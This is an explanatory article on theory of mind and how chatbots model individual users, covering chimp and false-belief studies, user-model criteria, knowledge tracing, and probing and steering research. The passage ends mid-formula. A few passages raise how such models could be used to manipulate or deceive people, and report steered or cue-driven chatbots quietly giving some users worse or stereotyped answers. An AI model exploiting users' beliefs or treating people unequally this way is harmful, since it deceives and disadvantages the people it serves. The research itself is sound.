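# Theory of mind in AI systems: why modelling an individual user is treated as a safety matter

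## Theory of mind, and how a chatbot comes to know about its user

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to someone and use these to predict or explain their behaviour. People use it constantly, mostly without noticing. A driver does so when slowing down because a pedestrian seems not to have seen the car. Psychologists have studied it in apes and children since the 1970s. More recently, AI researchers have studied it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some of them treat it as a safety matter. The concern is greatest for a chatbot that talks with the same person for months, because those conversations contain much evidence about what that person knows, gets wrong, wants and responds to.

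### Sarah and the bananas

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called the ability to attribute mental states a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and have to be inferred, and because the inferences can be used to predict what others will do. They thought attributing mental states was a primitive act that adults have to make an effort to suppress, and that it didn't require deliberate reasoning.

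Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They showed her four short videos of a man in a cage struggling to reach bananas, froze each video near the end, and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. The trainer left the room while she chose. Sarah picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials, and all three of her mistakes came on the same problem. They took this to mean that she understood what the man wanted and chose the picture of him getting it.

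Sarah might instead have recognised a familiar sequence and completed it, or chosen what she would have done herself. To test the second possibility, Premack and Woodruff filmed the same problems with two different actors, Sarah's favourite trainer, Keith, and a man they called Bill, for whom she had never shown any affection. She chose the successful outcome eight times out of eight for Keith but only twice in eight for Bill, otherwise preferring pictures in which things went wrong, such as Bill falling over the box. Her choices therefore depended on who the person was, but it remained open whether she could also credit different people with different *knowledge*. To test this, they showed her videos of an adult and a four-year-old doing the same six tasks. She chose the correct outcome five times out of six for each, but the tasks turned out to be ones that children of about that age can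 do anyway.

Researchers argued for decades about whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others or learn which cues go with which outcomes. Call (2001) found that they were still divided. A similar dispute has since arisen about language models.

### The false-belief test

In the banana videos, the man's beliefs about boxes and bananas were true, so an animal that knew how to reach a banana could pick the right photograph without any notion of what he believed. A false-belief test rules this out, because passing it requires predicting how someone will act on a false belief.

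The best-known version is the Sally-Anne test. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, used it to compare autistic children with other children, taking over a puppet play from the psychologists Wimmer and Perner. It goes like this:

1. Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and goes away.
2. While she is gone, Anne moves the marble from the basket to a box.
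3. Sally comes back. Where will she look for her marble?

Sally will look in the basket. Leslie (2000) points out that to answer correctly, a child must recognise both that Sally wants the marble and that she thinks it is in the basket. A child who considers only what Sally wants will answer "the box", where the marble actually is, while a child who considers only what she thinks will have no reason to expect her to look anywhere. Children can generally answer correctly by the age of about four, according to Leslie (1994), and language models of GPT-4's generation already matched adults on some tests of this kind.

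### Maya and the fractions

A classroom case has the same structure and will be the running example. Maya, an invented pupil learning fractions, believes that a larger denominator (the number below the line) makes a larger fraction. When asked whether 1/8 or 1/4 is larger, she says 1/8, because eight is more than four.

Predicting Maya's answer requires understanding what she believes, whereas predicting the right answer requires only arithmetic (1/4 is the same as 2/8, so it is more than 1/8). A teacher who understands her belief can also predict her answers to questions she has never seen. For example, she will say that 1/5 is more than 1/3 and that 1/10 is more than 1/2.

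Some questions would not reveal the belief. If the teacher asks Maya to compare 3/8 with 1/4, she will pick 3/8, and she will be right, since 1/4 is only 2/8. Her rule and the correct rule give the same answer, so the teacher can't tell which one she is using. The banana videos had the same weakness, and it is why a tutor who wants to find out what Maya thinks has to choose questions carefully.

### Beliefs, traits and goals

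Maya's idea about denominators is a belief, and probably a passing one, because a good lesson may get rid of it. People also predict each other from other things. *The social brain?* (Frith, 2007) lists lasting dispositions (such as being trustworthy or unreliable), short-lived emotions, desires, and beliefs, which steer behaviour even when they are false. In Frith's example, someone goes to the bookcase for a book that somebody else has borrowed without mentioning it. For a chatbot and its user, the main distinctions are between a belief, a trait, and a goal or value.

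A trait changes rarely, if at all. Thornton, Weaverdyck and Tamir (2019), in *The brain represents people as the mental states they habitually experience*, contrast being smart, which is normally an enduring trait, with being ashamed, which is normally a passing feeling. They also describe a good teacher, who notices that one student is shy and needs encouragement while another is overconfident and would benefit from a challenge. If Maya is shy, knowing this helps to predict whether she will say her answer about 1/8 and 1/4 out loud, but not what that answer will be.

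A goal is what someone is trying to bring about, and a value is what they care about more generally. Maya may want to understand fractions, or she may want to finish her homework before dinner. The chatbot should handle the same misconception differently in each case, and she will respond differently to the same explanation.

These attributions influence one another. When a dark bedroom suddenly turns cold, a superstitious person may conclude that there is a ghost, while a sceptic may conclude that the window has blown open. Long, Cuve and colleagues (2022), in *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds*, use this example to argue that people work out a person's thoughts partly from an estimate of what kind of person it is. They also noted that characters in stories like Sally's are fictional, so there is no actual belief to check an answer against. They instead filmed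 real people in mock job interviews, asked them in private what they were thinking, and had 55 participants watch the films and guess. Participants who misjudged someone's personality tended to misjudge their thoughts as well, and when they revised one estimate they tended to revise the other. These findings show only an association. The researchers tried to shift the personality estimates by swapping some of the written profiles, but the swap made no measurable difference.

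People may also form a lasting impression of someone from that person's passing mental states. Thornton and colleagues scanned the brains of one group while they thought about particular mental states, and of another group while they thought about sixty famous people. For each famous person, they added up the patterns for the states, weighted by how often that person was thought to be in each one. The sums resembled the pattern for the right person slightly but reliably more than the patterns for others, and they explained which people seem alike better than a list of traits did. If people do work this way, an impression of someone's character is largely a tally of moments, and a chatbot's record of several months of conversation contains many of them.

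### How a language model produces a reply

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose parts are loosely modelled on brain cells. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI capabilities and risks, gives a standard account of how developers build one. The network consists of layers of connected simple units ("neurons"), and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Developers first train the network on an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. In later stages, they use smaller sets of examples and feedback on the model's answers to make it useful for a particular purpose, such as conversation.

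The model processes a text and produces a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. At each step, the model's layers process the text as long lists of numbers called **activations**. The weights ordinarily stay the same between conversations, but the activations depend on the text. If the model represents the user as about ten years old and confused about denominators, it does so in the activations.

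Language models learn to predict text written mostly by people, and what people write depends on what they believe and want. In *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Nguyen (2025) suggests that a model may come to represent mental states because the text it learned to predict is full of inferences about them.

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. Much of what a chatbot retains about its users is stored in this other software rather than in the models.

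### Where information about a user can sit

**The current conversation.** Each time Maya sends a message, the system gives the model that message and as much of the earlier conversation as fits. The model's next reply can therefore draw on what she has stated outright ("I'm in year 5") and what her spelling or mistakes reveal. If she starts a new conversation and the product has no other store, none of this information carries over.

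**Stored memory.** Memory here means a product feature that keeps information about a user and supplies it to later conversations. Typically, software looks up whatever seems relevant and adds it to the text the model is about to process. OpenAI's announcement *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. In April 2024 ChatGPT gained "saved memories", a list of notes that it mostly wrote when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip in July. A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through a user's past chats and writes its own account of the person without being asked. A more capable version followed in June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*).

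One of OpenAI's examples involves a diver who asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list, but with memory it names the diver's camera, housing and flashes from earlier chats and recommends a part that fits. The announcement also deals with notes that go out of date, such as a record that still places the user in Singapore long after they have flown home. Similarly, a tutor's note that Maya misunderstands denominators is useful at first, but becomes a false belief about her once she understands them.

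A chatbot can learn about its user from sources other than chats. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Users can read and correct a summary of what the system remembers, though OpenAI warns that the summary may leave things out. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it.

A developer can also continue training a model on one person's data, which changes the model's weights. Information about Maya would then not be stored in a separate note that she or her parents could read, and removing it would be much harder than deleting a line from a list. More commonly, developers use data from users to improve a model for everyone. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information this way when a setting in a personal account allows it. That changes weights that all users share and does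 not give Maya a model fitted to her.

### The same knowledge in other hands

A tutor that knows Maya thinks 1/8 is more than 1/4 can help her by drawing two cakes, cutting one into four and the other into eight, and asking which slice she would rather have. But a shop that knew the same thing could offer her 1/8 off the price instead of 1/4 off, and she would think it was the better deal.

Premack and Woodruff had already come across this double use. They let young chimpanzees see which of two containers held food, and then brought in a trainer who did not know. One trainer shared the food if the animal's behaviour gave the place away, and another, in a different costume, kept it. The oldest of the four animals learned, over nearly two years of testing, to direct the selfish trainer to the empty container. The researchers cautioned that this might be a forerunner of lying rather than lying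 itself, since they could not tell what the animal thought the trainer believed. Nguyen draws the parallel with language models, arguing that people use theory of mind to deceive and exploit one another, and that a model that is good at it might help with fraud, prying into private beliefs, or winning unearned trust.

Human teachers could do most of these things too, and nobody proposes to keep them from understanding their pupils. Why should the same ability be a safety concern in a machine?

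## What counts as a model of one particular person

A **user model** is a system's representation of one particular person, which the system uses to predict that person or adapt its replies. Many systems hold information about people without modelling them. A language model may contain a user model, but the two are distinct.

### Mr Jones's bonus

Computer scientists were already arguing about what counts as a user model in the 1980s, when they were building programs to answer typed questions. In *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems*, Kass and Finin (1988) first considered including any knowledge about the user that a system uses to improve the interaction, even if that knowledge is only implicit in the system's design. They found this definition too broad because it includes every interactive program. Even a FORTRAN compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions,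 would have a user model, since its designers made assumptions about programmers.

Explicitly storing facts about a user isn't enough either, as Wahlster (1988) showed with a company database in *Distinguishing User Models from Discourse Models*. The database records that Mr Jones is 32 and has a bonus of 40. When he types "What is my bonus?", it answers "40". Given a rule that anyone over 30 with a bonus above 35 has status 10, it can also work out his status. Both answers use information about the user, but Wahlster would not call this a user model. One reason to agree is that Mr Jones's manager would get the same answers, because nothing the database does depends on what the person at the keyboard knows, wants or might misunderstand.

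Sparck Jones (1989), in *Realism about user modelling*, gave a more useful criterion. Pieces of information form a model when their connections, with each other or with the system's general knowledge, support predictions that can prompt the system to act. Kass and Finin also required the information to help cause the system's behaviour. They wanted it kept in a separate module too, which suited the programs of the time but would rule out a neural network by definition. The requirements about prediction and causation apply to both those programs and neural networks.

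Maya and her fractions show the difference. A tutoring system could have any of these:

- **General knowledge:** children often think that a larger denominator makes a larger fraction.
- **A stereotype:** Maya is in year 5, and pupils in year 5 tend to find fractions hard.
- **A stored fact:** on Tuesday, Maya said that 1/8 was more than 1/4.
- **A user model:** Maya believes that larger denominators make larger fractions, so she will probably say that 1/10 is more than 1/2, and she needs to see some cakes cut up first.

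General knowledge of pupils' mistakes can be valuable without being about any particular pupil. *Sharing a unit, measuring a length* (2026), a plan for teaching fractions, has teachers address Maya's misconception from grade 2, before they have met her. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) cites research in which pupils learned more from teachers who could predict the most common wrong answers. Language models encode some of this knowledge. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to identify the kind of misconception a maths question tends to provoke. The probes did well above chance even when the model had been given only the question. No pupil had answered yet, so the activations could not have contained a model of a particular pupil.

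Stereotypes are closer to user models, and some systems build user models from them. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) described Grundy, a program that recommended novels. Users described themselves in a few words, some of which triggered a set of assumptions about their tastes. Grundy revised these assumptions when the user liked or disliked a book. A stereotype is a reasonable first guess about a stranger, but whether the system ends up with a model of that person depends on whether it gets beyond that guess.

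### Revealed belief, consistency and control

A language model has no labelled record of each user that researchers can read, so they need another way to find out what it treats as true of a user. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Transluce, proposes one. In its example, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, and the model gives the rate for the euro. Asked "what is the capital", it answers Paris. If the user had mentioned Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo instead, the answers would have been about Japan. The model never states that the user is French, but its answers make sense only on that assumption.

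Some researchers use the term **revealed belief** for what a model's replies assume about the user. To measure it, they take a conversation and add follow-up questions whose answers depend on the attribute of interest, such as "Where can I renew my driver's license?" for nationality. A second language model judges what each reply assumes about the user, and the researchers combine the judgements. A revealed belief counts even if it is false, for example when the model takes an American on holiday for a local, because the researchers want to explain the model's behaviour, which follows from what the model assumes.

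A method meant to read the user model from the activations has to pass two tests. Here x is the conversation, h is the activations it produces, R(x) is the revealed belief, and Â(h) is the attribute that the method reads from h.

- **Consistency:** Â(h) = R(x). If the method reads "French", the model should go on to answer as if the user were French.
- **Control:** change h to h′, so that the method now reads a different value, a′. The revealed belief should change to a′ as well.

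The second test is necessary because a model might encode something about a user without using it. One of Transluce's own methods read attributes about as well as another but was much worse at changing the model's replies, so reading attributes well doesn't guarantee control over replies.

For Maya, the attribute would be her belief about denominators, and a follow-up might be "Can you give me some practice?" If the chatbot asks her to compare 1/3 and 1/5 and reminds her that more pieces means smaller pieces, its reply shows which belief it attributes to her. If editing the activations that represent this belief makes it set ordinary exercises instead, it was using that representation.

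The follow-up question used to measure revealed belief can create the belief it is supposed to detect. When Choi and colleagues asked a Llama model to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whoever the user was. They also accept that passing both tests does not single out one "true" representation inside the model, and they doubt that there always is one, though this hardly matters for predicting what a chatbot will do.

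A more serious gap is that a model could pass both tests by treating everyone who mentions the Eiffel Tower as French.

### Specificity

A third test, specificity, closes this gap. Predictions that use a person's own history must beat predictions from group membership alone. For a set of new questions, let

E(group) = the average distance between what the person does and what the group suggests

E(person) = the same average, when the prediction also uses the person's history

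A system passes the test if E(person) < E(group), meaning that its predictions about the person have a smaller error than predictions based on the group. Suppose 60% of Maya's class can say which of 1/3 and 1/5 is larger. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the group prediction for Maya is 0.6. If she gets it wrong, the error of that prediction is 0.6. A tutor that had seen her earlier answers might have predicted 0.1, for an error of 0.1. The questions have to be new, or a system could pass by looking up her old answers.

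One could fairly object that a history only places someone in a smaller group, such as "pupils who said 1/8 was more than 1/4 on Tuesday". With enough details, Maya will be the only member. There is no sharp line between a small group and an individual, so anyone who uses the test has to say which group they are comparing against. A baseline for "ten-year-olds" is easier to beat than one for "ten-year-olds in this class who got last week's homework wrong".

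A detailed record of one person may not be enough to produce a model of that person in particular. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" by giving a language model, usually GPT-4.1, one person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 19 studies, they compared the model's answers to new questions with that person's own. The average error, as a share of the scale, was 0.266 when the model was given no information about the person, 0.254 when it was given 14 demographic facts such as age and income, and 0.252 when it was given the full record. The difference between the last two was small enough to be chance, so on this measure the hundreds of answers added almost nothing to the demographic facts.

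But the full record did help the model tell people apart. The correlation between twins' answers and people's answers rose from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197 with the full record, which is still low. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model using demographics predicts 3 for both, while a model using the full record predicts 3 and 5. Both models are off by one for each person, but the second puts the two people in the right order. A company deciding which of a thousand customers to ring first may need only the order. A tutor choosing Maya's next question needs to know what Maya will say, so error is the better test for a user model.

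An average can also hide where personal information matters, because a user model can add little on questions that nearly everyone in a group answers alike. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of twins built from an existing survey, separated easy questions from hard ones, which a model with no personal data tended to get wrong. It found that moving from basic demographics to the richest records added 8.6 percentage points of accuracy on hard questions and only 2.2 on easy ones.

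### Bayesian knowledge tracing

A student model is a tutoring system's user model of what a learner knows and misunderstands. The classic way to build one is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson developed for the tutor described in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*. The tutor splits the subject into many small rules, estimates the probability that the student has learned each one, and updates the estimates as the student answers.

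Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, set out the method. A rule is either learned or unlearned, and P(L) is the probability that it is learned. Students who have learned it sometimes slip and answer wrongly, with probability S. Students who haven't sometimes guess correctly, with probability G. After an answer, Bayes' theorem gives

P(L | right) = P(L)(1 − S) / [P(L)(1 − S) + (1 − P(L))G]

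P(L | wrong) = P(L)S / [P(L)S + (1 − P(L))(1 − G)]

The student may also have learned the rule while working on the question, with probability T, so the tutor makes one more adjustment:

new P(L) = P(L | answer) + (1 − P(L | answer))T

Suppose the rule is how to compare fractions, with P(L) = 0.4, S = 0.1, G = 0.2 and T = 0.1. A right answer gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the adjustment for learning raises this to 0.775. A wrong answer gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48), or about 0.077, which rises to about 0.169.

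The tutor can turn these into predictions. The chance that a pupil's next answer is right is P(L)(1 − S) + (1 − P(L))G, which starts at 48% for every pupil. It rises to 74% after a correct answer and falls to 32% after a wrong one. Two classmates who answer differently therefore get different predictions after a single question, and a developer can check whether these are better than predicting 48% for everyone. The predictions still depend partly on group data, because Corbett and colleagues estimated S, G, T and the starting value from a representative group of students, then adjusted them for each individual's error rate. Students practised until the estimate for every rule reached 0.95. With the numbers above, three right answers in a row are enough, raising the estimate to about 0.99.

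Maya can manage that without understanding fractions. Suppose the tutor asks her to compare 3/8 with 1/4, then 4/5 with 1/2, then 5/6 with 2/3. Her rule happens to work each time, so the tutor records mastery. The tutor then asks for the largest of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The formulas put her chance of being right at 89%, but she picks 1/8. According to the formulas, this is most likely a slip, and P(L) falls only to 0.92.

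Better questions would reveal Maya's mistake sooner, but the record would still show only whether each answer was right or wrong. A pupil who picked 1/4 at random would get the same estimate as Maya. According to *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026), such methods typically track whether students answer correctly, not why they go wrong. Knowledge tracing is what Kass and Finin call an overlay model, which treats the student's knowledge as a subset of the system's. The system can therefore mark a correct rule as missing but cannot represent a false one. Their alternative is a perturbation model, which starts from the system's knowledge and allows the student's beliefs to differ from it.

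Researchers had been building student models that could include false rules since the 1970s. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) wanted to explain why a pupil makes a mistake as well as identify it. For example, a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column will say that 52 − 37 is 25, and make the same kind of mistake in other sums. Brown, Van Lehn and their colleagues analysed the work of thousands of students and compiled an extensive catalogue of such "bugs" in subtraction.

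Writing catalogues by hand is slow. In *Option Tracing*, Ghosh, Raspat and Lan (2021) instead extended knowledge tracing to predict which multiple-choice answer a student will choose. On one large set of school data, their models predicted the exact option about 66% of the time, compared with about 75% for the easier task of predicting right or wrong. They also grouped wrong options that seemed to come from the same error, and these groups partly matched an expert's. A tutor of this kind could predict that Maya will choose 1/8 over 1/4.

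### Some hard cases

A film recommender typically represents each viewer as a list of numbers learned from that person's ratings. Changing the numbers changes the recommendations. If the numbers also predict the viewer's ratings better than age and sex do, the recommender passes all three tests and has a user model. That model may contain nothing that corresponds to a belief or a reason, so a system can have a user model without having theory of mind.

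The chatbot that guesses a user's nationality from a reference to the Eiffel Tower meets the consistency and control criteria but not specificity, because it is only applying a stereotype to one person. That could change within a few messages. If the user mentions flying home to Ohio on Friday and the chatbot switches to dollars, it has started to use this person's history to correct its first guess.

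A stored profile that has no effect fails the control test, however detailed it is. It may still be a privacy problem, and it can become part of a user model as soon as software feeds it into a conversation. Written notes are easy to test by changing "misunderstands denominators" to "understands denominators" and checking whether Maya gets a different lesson.

A simulation trained on someone's writing is harder to classify. *AI YOU Town* (2026) separates simulations of a demographic group or a fictional character from simulations of a real individual, which must track changes in that person's behaviour and preferences. To pass the specificity test, the simulation would have to predict what the writer thinks about something new, and do so better than a simulation of someone with a similar background. Copying the writer's favourite phrases would not be enough. One possible measure comes from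 *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, a proposal on the website of the writer Gwern. The proposal treats a set of answers as informative if it lets a model identify who gave them and predict that person's other answers.

Kass and Finin call the broader category "agent models" and reserve "user models" for models of people the system is currently dealing with. A simulation of a novelist who never uses the system is therefore not a user model, however good it is. Kass and Finin also describe systems that simulate the user's reaction to a reply before giving it. A tutor that tested three explanations on a simulation of its student Maya, then gave Maya the one that worked best, would be using the simulation as a user model.

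### Prediction and understanding

A system can do well on these tests with little understanding, and none of them includes understanding as a criterion. According to *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026), specialised knowledge-tracing models predict students' responses better than language models do, although of the two, only a language model can explain what a denominator is.

Understanding adds the ability to predict what happens when something changes. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) offers a way to check for this in simulated pupils. A faithful simulation should keep its wrong answer until the feedback addresses the misconception behind it. If a simulated Maya says that 1/8 is more than 1/4 but gives in as soon as the tutor asks "Are you sure?", it has reproduced the real Maya's first answer but not her reasoning. The real Maya is sure of her answer and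 will change her mind when she sees the cakes.

Wahlster describes how a tutoring system must keep track of a student's beliefs. If a student says that San Francisco is the capital of California, the system records this as the student's belief. After telling the student that this is wrong, it must remove that belief from its record, and after naming Sacramento, it must add the new one. Its own information that Sacramento is the capital must stay the same throughout. This is a form of the Sally-Anne test, except that the belief belongs to a real person and can change during the conversation.

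Understanding in this sense is a matter of degree, and researchers can test for it by changing the evidence or the explanation and checking whether the predictions still hold. Whether a machine *really* understands anyone is a separate question, and a user model does not require such understanding. Farhana, Zainab and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Application in Educational Context*, warn developers of tutors not to infer real understanding from test scores alone.

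A shop can harm a customer without modelling her beliefs. Suppose Maya thinks 1/8 is more than 1/4 because 8 is more than 4. The shop can profit by offering her 1/8 off instead of 1/4 off if its sales records show that she buys more when the sign says 1/8. If it also knew what she believed, it could work out without any trial that 1/10 off would look even better to her and would cost the shop less.

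## Whether chatbots form a model of the user, and how accurate it is

A chatbot could adapt to people without representing them, just by learning which replies tend to follow which words. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have looked inside language models to find out whether the models represent users. They have mostly looked for traits such as age, gender and income, which are easier to label than specific beliefs. They found that models represent these traits and that the representations affect the replies. But some of the early evidence was weaker than it looked, and systems are still poor at predicting how one person differs from similar people.

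### Reading the user from the activations

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, studied Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chatbot model whose weights Meta had published. They tested whether its activations contained information about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. To train probes for these attributes, they needed thousands of conversations labelled with facts about the user, and no such collection was available. So they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write the conversations, playing users such as a child, a man or a wealthy person. The instructions asked for conversations that reflected the attribute.

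Researchers added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" (or the gender, or another attribute) to the end of each conversation and trained probes on the activations at that point. On conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute.

To test whether the model used this information, Chen and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model writes its reply. They trained a separate set of "control probes" for this on the activations at the end of the user's message. They wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, for example once steered towards "male" and once towards "female", and GPT-4 had to identify which answer was which. It was right 93% to 100% of the time, compared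 with 50% for guessing. Some of the changes would be hard for a user to notice. Asked how to get to Hawaii, the model offered both direct and connecting flights, but when steered towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

They then built the probes into a dashboard called TalkTuner. It showed the model's estimates of the user's four attributes beside the chat, with a percentage for each. Users could override any estimate and get a new answer. Nineteen people tried it, most of them with a background in science or technology. After six turns, the dashboard was correct on age, gender and education about 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, it was correct more often for men (70%) than for women (59%).

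One man kept getting suggestions for dresses because the model had classified him as a woman, and the dashboard correctly showed that the model was treating him as one. He also asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, and when he set his socioeconomic status towards "low", the model gave him only eight days. A woman found that she got better answers after setting her gender to male, which she said made her sad. She still preferred seeing the model's assumptions to "having it be invisible".

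### Names, jobs and hobbies

A finding about one model from 2023 is weak evidence about other chatbots. *What Kind of User Are You*, a 2025 follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reported that several open-weight chatbots (ones whose weights anyone can download) represent the same four attributes, and that these representations help cause the chatbots' replies.

The role-played users had made their attributes fairly obvious. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) tested what models infer from less explicit cues. They first trained probes on 2,500 short messages in which users stated their gender, race and class outright. Each message also described somebody else ("I'm poor, my neighbor is rich"), so the probes had to distinguish the user's attributes from the other person's. The researchers then applied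 the same probes to messages that mentioned only a name, a job or a hobby.

The probes still worked. In Magistral, a French model, they separated typically male from typically female first names with a score of 0.989, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When users mentioned their job, the gender the probe read from Qwen3, a Chinese model, closely followed the share of women in that job in the United States (correlation 0.87). The social class the probes read followed wages less closely, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70 in the three larger models. These associations probably come from the training text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked this in OLMo, a small model whose training data is public, and found that its associations between gender and jobs matched the balance of men and women in that data.

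These clues also affected career advice. GPT-5 declined more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. But the researchers also put the user's favourite sports into the prompt as a remembered fact and asked GPT-5 to choose between two jobs. It recommended the stereotypically male job in 83% of cases when the sports were associated with men, and in 63% when they were associated with women. A company that tested only the direct requests would have concluded that GPT-5 didn't base its advice on gender.

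A model whose assumptions match labour statistics can still be wrong about individuals. If it assumes every nurse is a woman, it will be right most of the time but wrong about every male nurse, and these experiments don't show how quickly it would correct itself.

Outside researchers can't read the activations of a closed model such as GPT-5, but its developer can. On its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic has described a method for its Claude models in which one copy of a model turns activations into a written description and another copy tries to rebuild the activations from that description. The descriptions sometimes mention traits of the user, such as gender or occupation. Training doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being faithful, so a trait that appears in one still needs to be checked.

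### What the model assumes and what is true

All of these probes were trained on labels for who the user was, or was supposed to be. Choi and colleagues at Transluce instead trained "decoders" on the model's revealed beliefs about the user. A decoder is a copy of the language model under study that receives its activations and answers questions about them in plain English, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" They built decoders for the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1. They trained them on 74 attributes, such as exercise habits, and held out six others, including gender and age, for testing.

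The most realistic test used PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and real people who had also filled in a survey about themselves. For the smaller model, the decoder matched the user's stated gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model. Both figures are not far above the 50% or so that guessing would get if men and women were equally common. The decoder did better at its intended task of predicting the model's revealed belief, which it matched 73% of the time, more often than a probe trained on the users' true gender.

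The 73% result applies only to gender in one fairly small model, because Choi and colleagues found no suitable follow-up questions for the larger model or for other attributes. Even for the smaller model, they found only two questions that didn't push it towards one gender, and they kept only conversations in which both questions got the same answer. For the larger model, they could compare the decoder's answers only with the truth, on a different set of conversations. The decoder was right 47% of the time, against 26% for an open question to the model and 6% for a multiple-choice one. Gender is a sensitive subject, and a more capable model may be less willing to state a guess about it. If so, asking chatbots what they think of their users will become a less reliable way to find out.

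The researchers also changed the model's assumptions by hand. In one conversation, a user says they can't start the day without a bowl of kimchi stew and asks for a Wikipedia-style summary of themselves. The researchers had found 14 neurons that mattered when the model took someone to be French. As they strengthened these neurons, the model became more likely to give France as the user's country. The decoder's reading changed accordingly, though the decoder had not been trained on such edits.

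Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, looked for a single compact representation that researchers could both read and edit. Their data included about 27,000 real conversations, along with some 31,000 adversarial prompts. The method works like this:

1. Show the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as income, political leaning and emotional state. Record the probability it gives to each answer.
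2. Compress the activations from the conversation into just 128 numbers.
3. Feed those numbers into a second copy of the model, which has not seen the conversation, and ask it the same questions.
4. Adjust the compression, and the way the numbers are fed in, until the second copy's answers match the first's.

Training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence D(b ‖ b̂), where b is the first copy's set of probabilities and b̂ is the second's. The divergence is zero when the two sets agree and grows the more they differ. The second copy's only information about this user is in the 128 numbers, so anything specific it gets right about the user must have come from them.

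In Llama 3.1, editing the numbers switched the model's answers about the user to the intended value 78% of the time, compared with 21% for an edit of the same size to the raw activations and 13% for a random one. Editing the numbers also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time. In the two other models Holmov and colleagues tested, the advantage over editing raw activations was smaller, at 23 and 13 percentage points. They also found that a model's assumptions about a user's intentions influence whether it refuses a request.

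Their comparison with older methods is more relevant to accuracy. They trained probes on messages with explicit cues about the user, as earlier studies had done. These probes scored 0.99 out of 1 for Llama on similar messages, but 0.43 on natural conversations, where the task was to read what the model had inferred. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both. Probes trained on explicit cues apparently learn to detect the cues themselves.

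The 128 numbers were also very similar from one user to the next. Most of their content described a default user, whom the models assumed, without much confidence, to be male, European, middle-income and apolitical. The researchers estimated that only about a fifth of the content was specific to the individual user. Because the method learns from the model's own answers, it can show what the model assumes about someone but not whether that is correct.

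### How much the words give away

A probe's accuracy means little unless we know how well a much simpler method would do. If a user writes "my teacher gave us fractions and mum says I can't play until I finish", a reader can guess from the words alone that the user is a child. The model's activations are computed from the text, so a probe may be detecting those same words, in which case its accuracy would not show that the model has drawn any conclusion from them.

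Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6*, tested this on Chen and colleagues' original conversations by training a simple classifier on counts of words, word pairs and short runs of letters. The classifier had no access to the activations and no knowledge of language beyond those counts. The table compares its accuracy with that of the original probes and gives the success rate for steering in the last column.

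| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone | Steering with control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

Every reading probe's accuracy was within the margin of error of the word-count classifier's, and every control probe's was lower. The classifier did as well when it saw only the user's side of the conversation, scoring 91% to 98%, so it didn't need the chatbot's replies. It had partly learned the style of the model playing the user, so its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% when Garg trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat.

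Garg proposes reporting a probe's score as a share of the room that simpler methods leave:

share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

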